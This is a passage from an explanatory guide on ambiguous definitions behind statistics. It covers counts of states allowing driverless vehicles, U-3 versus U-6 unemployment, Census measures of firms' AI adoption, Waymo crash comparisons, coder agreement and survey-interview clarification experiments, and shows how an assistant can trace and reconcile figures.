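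Naess's remedy was to make the sentence more precise. In *Ambiguity in a dialectical perspective*, Jan Albert van Laar adapts Naess's definition as follows. In a given context, sentence S is less ambiguous than sentence T if T could mean everything S could mean and at least one other thing. The new sentence can therefore only mean things the old one could have meant. "Most states offer tax breaks to robotaxi companies" is more specific than "most states allow driverless vehicles", but it isn't a more precise version of it, because nobody who said the second would have meant the first.

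A sentence can usually be made more precise in several ways, and whether it is true may depend on which one people choose. "Most states allow driverless vehicles" could become any of three sentences, none of which is a more precise version of another. On the July 2026 table, "most states permit some form of deployment" is true (28 states), and "most states let companies deploy Level 4 and 5 vehicles generally with nobody aboard from the start" is false (21 states). The third, "most states don't forbid them", is true if anything the law doesn't mention is permitted.

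Each could be made more precise still, but it is sensible to stop once the remaining readings all give the same answer. "Most states permit some form of deployment" is true whether or not Virginia's crash-cushion trucks count, because 27 is still a majority. Someone who wants the exact total, however, has to decide whether those trucks count.

### A word that shifts within an argument

A single speaker can equivocate. Walton repeats an old textbook example: every good law should be obeyed, the law of gravitation is a good law, and therefore the law of gravitation should be obeyed. The argument's *middle term*, the one that appears in both premises and links them, is "good law". The first premise is plausible only if a law is something that a court or government lays down, and the second only if a law is a regularity in nature, so one premise fails under either meaning.

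Nobody is likely to fall for that example, but a similar argument about vehicles might pass unnoticed. States that allow driverless vehicles let them run with nobody inside. New York allows driverless vehicles. Therefore New York lets them run with nobody inside. The middle term is "allow driverless vehicles", and a table shows the shift:

| Meaning of "allow driverless vehicles" | "States that allow them let them run empty" | "New York allows them" |
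|---|---|---|
| Permit running with nobody aboard | True | False |
| Permit testing of Level 4 vehicles, even with a driver aboard | False | True |

No row has "true" in both columns, so the argument is equivocal in van Laar's sense. One reading makes the reasons acceptable, another makes the step to the conclusion acceptable, and no reading does both. An assistant can check for this by keeping one meaning fixed through the whole argument, then doing the same with the next.

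*Pragma-dialectics*, a theory of how people should argue to resolve a difference of opinion, has a rule against wording that is "insufficiently clear or confusingly ambiguous". The rule also requires everyone to interpret the other side's wording as carefully and accurately as possible. People can break it without meaning to, as *Evaluating Unclarity In Judicial Decisions* (2002) points out. An assistant breaks it by repeating "35 states allow autonomous trucks" without saying that "allow" includes allowing testing.

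Neither Walton nor van Laar thinks people can avoid ambiguity altogether, because a speaker can't foresee how every listener will take a word. People therefore need a way to repair it when it comes up. The logician Charles Hamblin, whose account Macagno examines, treated equivocation as a point of order, like an objection to procedure in a meeting. People pause the discussion to sort out the wording, then return to the subject.

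Van Laar also puts a burden of proof on anyone who complains that a sentence is ambiguous. They have to state the different readings, and the speaker may then choose one or offer another. Saying "It depends what you mean by 'allow'" is therefore not enough. A complaint that meets the standard would be "If 'allow' includes testing, the total is 36, and if it means deployment only, it is 28." To charge the speaker with equivocation, the critic also has to show that the argument fails on every reading the speaker might choose. Van Laar's later *Ambiguity in argument* adds ways for the parties to challenge a complaint about ambiguity, partly to discourage nitpicking. Users would want a similar way to object to an assistant that questions too many words.

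An assistant usually can't ask a document's author which meaning they intended. Walton wrote ten rules for such cases, drawing on principles for interpreting statutes and religious texts. If the text has already defined a term, that definition applies, so the definition early in Farrah's testimony applies to the total of 26 given much later. In a technical field, the reader should presume the technical meaning. The reader should also presume that a repeated word keeps its meaning, and can treat a clear use of a word as evidence about an unclear one.

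These presumptions apply within a single text, so they give no reason to think that "deployment" means the same in Farrah's testimony as in the IIHS table. Walton also prefers readings that keep a text from contradicting itself. That is fair to a single author, but two sources may disagree, as they do over Connecticut.

An author's statement about how they want a word understood also deserves some weight, but Walton notes that authors may change their minds once they see that the original meaning could get them into trouble. A politician whose total turns out to include test permits might say they meant testing all along, so what they wrote before anyone objected is better evidence.

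### What elimination can miss

The philosopher Inga Vermeulen objects that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, don't cover every verbal dispute. For Vermeulen, what matters is what each speaker is trying to convey, as Knoll explains in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (2021). Knoll gives the example of Anna, a German speaker who says that one billion is 10⁶ because she has mixed up the English words "billion" and "million". Ben says it isn't. Both of them know their arithmetic. Anna and Ben contradict each other, and Anna is wrong, if we go only by what the sentence means in English, but they agree if we go by what each was trying to say.

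Chalmers's account can handle this case. It counts the dispute as verbal because the dispute arises from Anna's false belief about what "billion" means. It also covers words that depend on context, such as "tall" when one person is thinking of academics and another of basketball players.

The objection is stronger when no word in the sentence causes the misunderstanding. Chalmers's method of elimination begins by barring a term in the disputed sentence, but Knoll points out that the expression behind a misunderstanding may be one that nobody has uttered. Suppose a commentator says "35 states already permit it", thinking of trucks, and a listener assumes that "it" means robotaxis. Barring "permit" won't reveal the difference. Dates cause the same trouble, since two people can use every word alike while one is describing February and the other August. It is safer to restate the whole claim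 with every part of the counting rule filled in, including the parts that nobody mentioned.

Elimination also assumes that each person has a definite meaning in mind. Kocurek's *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* compares using a word to planning an evening out. Someone can decide to eat at a restaurant without choosing which one. They can likewise use "sandwich" for grilled cheese and not for soup without deciding about burritos. A user who asks how many states allow driverless cars may never have thought about whether test permits count. If so, the assistant won't find a hidden definition by studying the question's wording more closely, because the user hasn't settled on one yet.

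Most of these examples involve one word with two meanings. *More than merely verbal disputes* (Miranda Vilchis, 2021) describes the reverse, in which two people use different names for the same thing. They might argue over whether Gaius Octavius was the first Roman emperor because one of them knows him only as Caesar Augustus. Sources on vehicles use "automated", "autonomous", "self-driving" and "driverless", sometimes for the same category and sometimes not. Even different definitions can cover exactly the same cases, and then choosing between them doesn't change the total.

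### When the law or an expert fixes the meaning

People often use a word to mean whatever the experts or the law mean by it. Chalmers changes the squirrel story to allow for this. Suppose both people use "go round" in whatever sense their community gives it, and the community gives it only one. They mean the same thing by the sentence, and one of them is wrong. Chalmers still calls the dispute verbal, because it comes from a disagreement about what "go round" means. But finding out how the community uses the phrase would settle it, so offering the two people a choice of meanings would be a mistake.

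Van Laar takes an example from a Dutch court case. A man who had been drinking, and whose licence a judge had suspended, needed to move his car. Since he wasn't allowed to drive, he walked beside it with the motor running and pushed it towards a car park, and the police arrested him. Van Laar imagines the defence lawyer arguing that the man did not drive, and that a court can convict only someone who drove. The man didn't drive in the everyday sense, but the judge in van Laar's version interprets the word in the law more widely, to include what he did. A person in that position needs an assistant to tell them which meaning the statute uses, rather than explain that "driving" has two.

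An assistant can often look up the legal meaning of "autonomous vehicle" for a single state. A national count is harder because states differ on whether Level 3 cars qualify. A user who means "driverless in the legal sense" is relying on the law, which has more than one definition. The assistant could apply each state's own definition or use one definition for all fifty states, and the totals could differ.

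### Why "just semantics" can be wrong

Kocurek separates disputes that rest on confusion from those in which both sides know they use a word differently. New York's sales tax of nearly 9% applies to sandwiches, and the state's tax bulletin counts burritos as sandwiches. Two people can agree about every ingredient of a burrito and still argue over whether to call it a sandwich. If they are legislators revising the tax, the definition they choose affects how much tax is owed. They understand each other, and they can give reasons for adopting one definition over another.

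Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter, for instance in laws and contracts, or when a word such as "torture" or "terrorism" affects how people judge an act. He is less sympathetic to the claim that one definition must be the real one. Suppose two people accept that 28 states permit deployment and 36 permit testing or deployment, and one of them asks how many *really* allow driverless vehicles. On Chalmers's view, the remaining question is how people use "allow". A linguist could study that, but the answer wouldn't tell anyone more about what the states permit. This seems right for a reader who wants to understand state policy, but it would be poor advice for a company whose permit depends on a word in a statute.

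Talking past each other is also different from not really disagreeing, and *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, a thesis from the University of St Andrews, gives a separate account of each. A union official and an industry lobbyist might use "driverless truck" differently and also disagree about whether a truck is safe with nobody in the cab. Clarifying the term would improve their argument, but they would still disagree about safety.

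The exception in step 3 of the method also applies here. Chalmers warns that some words are so basic that barring them leaves no way to express the disagreement. Two people might agree on every rule a state has for autonomous vehicles, and on the number of crashes, but disagree about whether the rules are adequate. If the assistant bars "adequate", they will say "acceptable", and if it bars that too, they will talk about what the state ought to do. If it bars all moral language, they will still disagree but have no way to express it. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare and gives "car" as an example of a word that isn't basic in this way. If people agree on everything else about an object and differ only over whether it is a car, their dispute is verbal.

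Knoll says that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. The same caution seems fair for professional compilers of statistics. Before attributing a gap between two figures to their definitions, an assistant should be able to state both definitions and name at least one case that they treat differently.

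### Signals to check in a text

An assistant can't run the whole method on every number, but it can quickly check for each of the following signals. Only testing can show how reliably models detect them.

- The totals are too far apart for measurement error. Sampling can't explain a gap between two counts of states, but it can explain a small one between polls. For two polls of 1,000 randomly chosen people each, with results near 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points only one time in twenty. A gap of fifteen points suggests a different question, a different population, a change over time or a mistake. A small gap doesn't rule out a difference in definition, as the lists of 36 and 38 states show.
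- The source's term differs from the speaker's. Someone who cites the Congressional Research Service's count of 43 states with related legislation as 43 that "allow driverless cars" has changed the category. The assistant can search the source for the speaker's word and, if it isn't there, look at what the source counted instead. The two terms may turn out to be synonyms.
- A category word has no threshold. "Allow", "driverless" and "in service" all sound definite until someone tries a borderline case. If the text doesn't settle whether a state that permits only tests with a driver aboard would count, the assistant needs to find the counting rule before repeating the total.

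## Tracing a figure to its counting rule

A user who has read that US unemployment is 4.1% may also see it given as 7.9% or even 23.5%. All three figures are for October 2026, and each publisher explains what it counts. To explain the differences, an assistant has to trace each figure to its original publisher and write down the counting rule. This work is mostly clerical, and the usual mistake is to stop too soon.

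### From the quotation to the source

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the first publisher. Follow the citation on the page that quotes the figure, then the citation on the next page, and so on back to the organisation that did the counting.
2. Read that organisation's notes, including footnotes, technical appendices and, for a survey, the exact wording of the question.
3. Record the thing counted, the population, the threshold, the period, the treatment of unclear cases and who did the classifying. If the source doesn't specify one of these, leave it blank instead of guessing.
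4. Compare the original figure with the quoted one, checking the unit and the date of publication as well as the number.

Citations can be hard to follow. In Farrah's Senate testimony, the claim that Waymo's vehicles have 89% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco has the footnote "Id. at 14". "Id." is lawyers' shorthand for the source in the previous note, in this case a January 2026 report by Farrah's own trade association. A search tool that fetches only that footnote gets a page number and no title. An assistant that stops at the testimony might also credit the figure to the Senate instead of the association.

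The official unemployment rate is easier to trace. The first publisher is a federal agency, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) contains enough detail for a complete record:

| Part of the rule | Official unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| Thing counted | Unemployed people, as a percentage of the labour force (the employed plus the unemployed) |
| Population | Civilians aged 16 and over, outside institutions such as prisons |
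| Threshold | No work in the survey week, available for work, and active efforts to find a job in the past four weeks |
| Period | Generally the calendar week containing the 12th of the month |
| Unclear cases | People on temporary layoff who expect to go back count as unemployed even if they aren't looking; people who work unpaid for at least 15 hours in a family business count as employed |
| Who classifies | The Bureau, from answers to a series of questions in a survey of about 60,000 households |

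People often forget to ask who did the classifying. In this survey, the Bureau rather than the respondent decides who counts as unemployed. Someone who wants a job but last looked for one in the spring might well tell a pollster they're unemployed, but the Bureau puts that person outside the labour force. A poll that let people classify themselves could get a different percentage from the same households.

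### From 4.1% to 7.9%

The 7.9% is U-6, the broadest of six rates that the Bureau publishes each month. The official rate is U-3. Each rate after it adds another group of people, and the October release has the counts needed to check the arithmetic:

| Rate | Group added | Calculation (thousands of people) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-3 | | 7,068 ÷ 170,683 | 4.1% |
| U-4 | 448,000 discouraged workers | 7,516 ÷ 171,131 | 4.4% |
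| U-5 | 1,191,000 other people marginally attached to the labour force | 8,707 ÷ 172,322 | 5.1% |
| U-6 | 4,840,000 people working part time for economic reasons | 13,547 ÷ 172,322 | 7.9% |

Discouraged workers want a job, are available for one and have looked in the past year, but they haven't looked in the past four weeks because they think there are no jobs for them. The other marginally attached people fit the same description but stopped looking for another reason, such as childcare. Both groups are outside the labour force, so the Bureau adds them to both the top and bottom of the fraction. The part-timers want full-time work but had their hours cut or couldn't find a full-time job. They are already in the labour force because they have jobs, so the Bureau adds them only to the top.

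The part-timers account for about three-quarters of the gap between U-3 and U-6. More than a third of the people counted in U-6 therefore have a job, so it would be false to say that "7.9% of workers are jobless". U-6 also doesn't cover everyone who wants work. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, but only 1.6 million of them met the conditions for being marginally attached.

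The 23.5% figure comes from a much broader rule. *Nearly One in Four in U.S. Labor Force Is Functionally Unemployed* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reported it as the share of the labour force that was "functionally unemployed". *Nearly one in four workers functionally unemployed says Ludwig Institute*, from the Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, defines the term to cover the jobless, people who want full-time work and can't find it, and people who earn poverty wages, capped at $26,000 a year in 2025 dollars. Someone who works full time for low pay can therefore be functionally unemployed but employed under all six of the Bureau's rates. The institute has a reasonable interest in low pay, but a user who hears "nearly a quarter of workers are unemployed" will probably picture people without jobs.

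Comparisons also go wrong when the two figures have different dates or adjustments. The official rate fell to 4.0% in November, so comparing it with October's U-6 mixes months. October's 4.1% and 7.9% are both seasonally adjusted, meaning statisticians have removed the usual ups and downs of the year. Without the adjustment, they were 3.9% and 7.5%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes November's fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000. The rate can drop without anybody finding work, since people who stop looking are no longer counted as unemployed.

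A figure may change after publication even when the counting rule and the month stay the same. In its 2025 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment for November 2025 at 4.6%. The current figure is 4.5%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The Bureau's monthly count of new jobs, which comes from a survey of employers, changes much more. The count for September 2026 was first 29,000, then 60,000 and then 3,000. Three people could each quote a different Bureau figure for that month correctly, so the record should include the release date.

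### Specification error and business use of AI

A publisher may follow its counting rule perfectly and still measure something other than what the user wants to know. This is called specification error. A recent example comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the main source on how many US firms use AI.

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". By late 2025, about 10% said yes. In November, the bureau replaced those words with "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share then jumped to 17% and attributes the jump to the new wording. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in November.

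Specification error is one part of *total survey error*, a framework for all the ways a survey's estimate can differ from the truth. The list of firms may leave some out (frame error). Some firms may not reply (nonresponse error), and those that do may misunderstand the question or misremember the answer (measurement error). Staff may code or weight the answers incorrectly (processing error). Surveying only a sample of firms adds sampling error. Specification error comes before all of these, when someone turns a concept into a question.

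The effect of a counting rule is easy to confuse with measurement error. If a manager answers no because nobody told them that the sales team uses a chatbot, the answer is wrong, which is measurement error. The furniture maker's answer in October was right, and it misleads only someone who wanted to know about AI use of every kind.

Statisticians often summarise total error with this formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

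Variance is the scatter from one sample to the next, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, and specification error usually adds to it. Suppose the true share of firms using AI for any purpose is 17%, but the survey question covers only production, so the answers centre on 10%. With a random sample of 1,000 firms, the scatter is about 0.95 percentage points and the bias is 7 points, for a typical total error of √(7² + 0.95²), or about 7.1 points. With 100,000 firms, the total error is still 7.0 points, so the larger survey would be no more useful, even though it would look far more authoritative.

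Whether there is an error depends on what the user wants to know. For an economist studying AI on the production line, the old question was better because the new one also covers marketing and bookkeeping. An assistant can therefore say that a figure doesn't fit the user's question, but it shouldn't call the figure wrong for that reason.

The change of wording also doesn't explain everything. European statistical agencies list eight AI technologies and ask firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. About five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to the roughly 7% of US firms that used AI in production in early 2025, and calculated that about 34% should be using it for some purpose. The new American question produced half that figure. Leaving out the smallest firms, as the European survey does,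 made little difference. The economists think the list may matter, since the American survey asks one general question with a few examples. A firm that transcribes its phone calls might not think of that as AI until it sees speech recognition on a list.

The unit being counted matters as much as the wording. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% when the researchers weighted firms by number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more. It includes everyone at a firm where anyone uses AI, so it isn't the share of workers who use it. Surveys of workers have found that 35% to 40% use AI on the job. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) also reports a 32% figure, but it is the share of firms with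 100 to 249 employees that said they used AI in the spring.

### Reconciling two totals

When both publishers name their cases, an assistant can account for a gap exactly. For item lists A and B:

total of A − total of B = cases only in A − cases only in B

Cases on both lists add equally to both totals, so only the cases on just one list need explaining. A *reconciliation table* shows each of those cases and why it is missing from the other list.

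Here is an invented example. A town council reports that eight libraries in the town open on Sundays, and the local newspaper reports seven. Five libraries are on both lists, which leaves five to explain:

| Library (invented) | Council's list | Newspaper's list | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairview | Yes | No | Opens on Sundays only in summer, and the newspaper checked in March |
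| Grange | Yes | No | Opens its reading room, but visitors can't borrow books |
| Hilltop | Yes | No | The newspaper misread the timetable |
| Ivy Road | No | Yes | A charity runs it, and the council counts only its own libraries |
| Junction | No | Yes | Began opening on Sundays in February, after the council's count |

Three libraries are only on the council's list and two are only on the newspaper's, so the gap is 3 − 2 = 1. An assistant that compared only the totals would look for one missing library, find Hilltop and stop. But once the newspaper corrects its mistake, both totals are eight and the lists still disagree about four libraries. Someone who wants to borrow a book on a Sunday in March needs to know about Grange and Fairview, but couldn't tell from the matching totals that the lists disagree.

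Each reason in the last column should point to a part of a counting rule or to a mistake. If the assistant can't find a reason, it should write "unexplained", as it would have to for Illinois in the two lists of state laws. Filling the space with a plausible but guessed difference of definition would make the table look complete when it isn't.

The unemployment rates are a simpler case because everyone in U-3 is also in U-6, so the three groups that U-6 adds explain the whole gap. When a publisher can't name the cases, an assistant can still reconcile the totals using the size of each group. The Bureau will never publish a list of unemployed people, but it does publish those sizes.

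Even without lists or groups, the totals limit how much two counts can overlap. If A has *a* cases, B has *b*, and the population has *N*, then they share at least *a* + *b* − *N* cases (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Counts of 26 and 35 among fifty states must share at least 11 states and can share up to 26. Two counts of 26 could share as few as two.

An assistant can sometimes rebuild a missing list by applying the published rule to public records. If the rebuilt total differs from the published one, either the rule is incomplete or someone has made a mistake. Comparing subtotals by year or region helps to locate the difference. A matching total is encouraging, though mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The compiler almost certainly has the original list, so a user who needs certainty can ask for it.

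### Robotaxi crashes and the human benchmark

Claims about robotaxi safety are harder to reconcile than counts of libraries, because each claim compares two rates, each with its own counting rule. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over nearly 50 million miles of driving, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) breaks the results down by city and type of crash.

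Waymo's own analysis (2026) covers more than 220 million miles up to the end of March. Farrah's testimony adds four comparisons, one from the trade association's report, one from the reinsurer Swiss Re and two from an earlier Waymo study.

| Reduction | What counts | Place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Police-reportable crashes | San Francisco | Streetsblog USA, on the IIHS study |
| 68% | Police-reportable crashes | Four cities | IIHS |
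| 76% | Police-reportable crashes | Phoenix | Streetsblog USA, on the IIHS study |
| 76% | Property damage claims | Not stated | Farrah, citing Swiss Re |
| 81% | Crashes with an injury | Four cities | Streetsblog USA, on the IIHS study |
| 82% | Crashes with any reported injury | Five areas | Waymo |
| 85% | Single-vehicle crashes | Four cities | Streetsblog USA, on the IIHS study |
| 85% | Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | Not stated | Farrah, citing Waymo |
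| 89% | Crashes with an injury | San Francisco | Farrah, citing the association |
| 94% | Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | Five areas | Waymo |
| 96% | Crashes at intersections with an injury | Not stated | Farrah, citing Waymo |

All of these comparisons favour Waymo, so an assistant can give a short answer to a user who asks only whether its cars crash less than people do. The size of the advantage depends on what is counted. It is generally larger for more serious crashes, and someone who says "Waymo is 76% safer" might mean crashes in Phoenix or insurance claims from a 2023 study of 3.8 million miles.

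The widest gap within one city is in San Francisco, where the reduction is 35% in one study and 89% in the other. The threshold explains part of the gap, since the 89% is for injury crashes only. But the human benchmarks differ too. In Farrah's figures, human drivers in San Francisco have 8.04 *injury* crashes per million miles on surface streets, about twice the 4.06 in the IIHS study, which includes crashes without injuries. Injury crashes can't outnumber all crashes in the same place under the same rules, so the two benchmarks must differ in some other way. San Francisco's streets may be more dangerous than the average of the four cities, and the association may also have adjusted for unreported crashes. An assistant would have to read the association's method to find out, and until then it shouldn't attribute the whole gap to the threshold.

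Streetsblog USA suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistency in which crashes are police-reportable. If people in San Francisco report fewer minor crashes than people in Phoenix, San Francisco's human crash rate will be too low, and Waymo's advantage will look smaller than it is.

Walford (2026) describes in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* how the IIHS researchers had to do a lot of classifying to compare robotaxis fairly with human drivers. Drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and around half of all crashes go unreported. Until a federal rule changed in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records, then dropped about a quarter of the reported crashes, for instance because the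 automation was off or no real crash had occurred. For each remaining crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They coded a crash as reportable if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene.

These judgements could affect the result. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, Waymo had a little over 60 reportable crashes in the study. If stricter coders had added ten more, the reduction would have been about 64% instead of 68%. That wouldn't change the conclusion, but the shift is bigger than a reader would expect from such a precise-looking percentage.

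### Measuring agreement between coders

Researchers check this kind of judgement by having two people classify the same cases separately. The simplest measure is the percentage on which they agree, but some agreement happens by luck. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

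A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 crash reports. Both mark the same 40 as police-reportable and the same 45 as not reportable. The first coder alone marks another 10 as reportable, and the second alone marks another 5. They agree on 85 of the 100 reports, a proportion of 0.85.

Multiplying the two coders' rates for each category and adding the products gives the agreement expected by chance. The first coder marked 50% of the reports as reportable and the second marked 45%, so by chance they would agree on 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.50 of them. With an observed agreement of 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

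The correction matters most when one category is rare. If each coder marks five of the 100 reports as reportable, but they never mark the same one, they still agree on 90% of the reports. Kappa is about −0.05, which better reflects their failure to agree on any reportable crash. For more than two coders, or when some cases are missing, researchers often use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

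A high kappa shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but the rule still may not fit the user's question. Two coders could agree on every crash that an insurer would pay for, and their count would still be wrong for someone who wants to know about deaths. Low agreement suggests that the category is vague, so an assistant should be suspicious of small differences between totals.

### When the trail fails

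Sometimes a number's citations never lead to a counting rule. In *circular citation*, a website publishes a number without a source, a newspaper quotes the website, and the website later cites the newspaper. Each page now has a reference, but nobody has counted anything. An assistant can look for the earliest dated appearance of the number and check whether that page describes a method. If it doesn't, the number has no known counting rule.

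A milder and more common problem is that several pages depend on one source. IIHS's announcement, Walford's article and Collision Repair Mag all give the 68% figure for Waymo, but they all take it from one study. Shared wording and shared mistakes are good clues to a common source. The 2023 table of state laws lists Alaska where it should list Arkansas, so another document with the same error would very likely have copied that table.

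Details also get lost as a figure is repeated. Collision Repair Mag's headline attributes the 68% reduction to "robotaxis", but the study's comparison covers only Waymo. Walford explains that other companies don't publish how many miles they drive, so nobody can work out their crash rates. The study therefore can't support the claim about robotaxis in general, though that claim might be true.

Sometimes the definition changes partway through a series. On the website Old/New, Poleg shows the Census Bureau's figures for business use of AI with a visible break in November 2025, so that readers don't mistake the jump for growth. An assistant should report the two measures separately: use in production rose from about 7% in early 2025 to about 10% late that year, and use in any business function was 17% to 20% from December to May. It should not say that "AI use more than doubled in a year", because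 that compares answers to two different questions.

Figures on firms' plans have the same problem. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. The Census Bureau also changed the wording between those two surveys.

To join the old and new series properly, the Census Bureau would need answers to both questions from the same period. Someone could multiply the older figures by 1.7, the ratio of 17% to 10%, but this assumes that firms adopted AI for marketing and administration at the same pace as for production. The loss of comparability was controversial inside the Census Bureau, and an economist who worked on the survey opposed the new wording for that reason, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp, a financial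 software company, supported the change because it thinks back-office uses matter.

Changes in reporting rules can also make figures from before and after the change hard to compare. The 2025 amendment on robotaxi crashes brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so companies no longer have to report some minor scrapes. A fall in reported crashes after the amendment might reflect safer vehicles or only the looser rule.

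The series may also be missing values. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no household data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so there is no unemployment rate for that month. A chart that joins September to November with a straight line makes it look as if there is one. If a user asks for the October rate, the assistant should say that it doesn't exist rather than read a value off the line.

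The original page may be gone, or its publisher may have replaced the contents. Waymo regularly updates its online safety page, where it now reports data covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026, so a reader who follows an old link to check an older figure will find a different one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its table of the six unemployment rates every month. A web archive at the University of North Texas holds an old copy of *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization*, which lists the official rate for November 2012 as 7.7%. Such a copy preserves the definitions and figures as they stood then, before any revision.

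If there is no archived copy, a later edition may contain the same definitions, but the assistant has to say that it is relying on that edition. If it finds neither, it can report who quoted the number and when, and say that the counting rule is unknown. It can't use the number to settle a disagreement with a figure whose rule it knows.

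## Deciding whether to ask the user what they mean

An assistant that has found the rules behind the counts of 21, 28 and 36 states still doesn't know which count the user wants. It can ask before answering, for instance whether to count states that allow only testing. It can answer under the most likely reading and label it: "28 states, counting any form of deployment." Or it can answer under each of the main readings: "28 states allow some form of deployment, and 21 of those allow it generally with nobody aboard."

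Asking the user what they mean delays the answer and makes more work for them. If the assistant instead assumes one meaning, it may choose the wrong one, and if it covers several, the answer takes longer to read. Survey researchers faced a similar choice long before chatbots, and their experiments are the best evidence on the effects of helping people with the meaning of a word.

### Interviews with and without definitions

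Government surveys use ordinary words but give them official definitions. In *standardised interviewing*, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written. If respondents ask what a word means, the interviewer repeats the question or says "whatever it means to you". This is meant to keep interviewers from influencing the answers by ensuring that everyone hears the same words. In *conversational interviewing*, the interviewer reads the same question but may then explain the official definition, whether or not the respondent asks.

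The psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad compared the two techniques in an experiment published in 1997. Professional interviewers telephoned people in a laboratory and asked them twelve questions about work, housing and purchases, taken from three large government surveys. Respondents answered for fictional people, using floor plans, job descriptions and receipts that the interviewers couldn't see. The researchers therefore knew the right answer under each official definition. Half of the cases were simple and half complicated. When the question was about buying household furniture, a receipt for an end table was a simple case, while one for a floor lamp was complicated because the official definition excludes lamps.

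Almost everyone got the simple cases right in both standardised and conversational interviews. On the complicated cases, respondents were right 28% of the time in standardised interviews and 87% in conversational ones, according to Conrad and Schober's 2005 review, *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*. Accuracy improved both when respondents asked for help and when interviewers offered it unasked, as Conrad notes in *Conversational Interviewing*.

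Even this result is easy to misread. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) describe answers about complicated cases as "almost 60 percent more accurate" in conversational interviews. They mean percentage points, whereas raising 28% by 60% would bring accuracy to only about 45%.

*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) tested whether partial help would bring most of the benefit. The study kept the two original groups and added three. In some groups, interviewers could clarify a word only when respondents asked, while in others they could also volunteer an explanation. Some interviewers had to read the official definition aloud, while others could put it in their own words.

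| Who could start a clarification | Wording | Accuracy on complicated cases | Median interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| Respondent only | Official definition | 59% | 7.8 minutes |
| Respondent only | Interviewer's own words | 55% | 7.4 minutes |
| Respondent or interviewer | Official definition | 66% | 7.6 minutes |
| Respondent or interviewer | Interviewer's own words | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

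Letting respondents ask for a definition roughly doubled their accuracy, but they still got about four in ten complicated cases wrong. They did much better only when interviewers could both volunteer help and choose their own words.

Across the five groups, accuracy on the complicated cases rose by about seven percentage points with each extra minute. An ordinary interview would probably gain less per minute, because the researchers deliberately made half of the cases complicated. Some of the extra time did no good. People in the most conversational interviews spoke more than four times as many words about the simple cases as people in standardised ones, although those cases needed no discussion. And in 46 complicated cases, interviewers explained only parts of the definition that were irrelevant to the respondent's situation. Respondents got 33% of those right, barely better than with no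 help.

In their 2000 telephone study, Conrad and Schober tested the technique on people answering questions about their own lives. Interviewers called 227 people from a national sample twice, about a week apart. The first interview was standardised for everyone, and the second was conversational for about half of them. Conrad and Schober had no records to check the answers against, so they looked at how many answers changed between interviews and whether the purchases people listed fitted the official definitions.

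Respondents changed 22% of their answers when the second interview was conversational and 11% when it was standardised. In the conversational interviews, 95% of the purchases they listed fitted the definitions, compared with 57% in the standardised ones. One respondent had told the first interviewer that five people lived in the home, including a sister at college. The second interviewer explained that students living away don't count, so the respondent changed the answer to four. The conversational interviews took nine minutes instead of five, a much smaller increase than in the laboratory, perhaps because complicated cases are less common in real life. In *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, Conrad and Schober leave the choice to researchers, who can keep interviews short and risk some misunderstanding or spend more time to avoid it.

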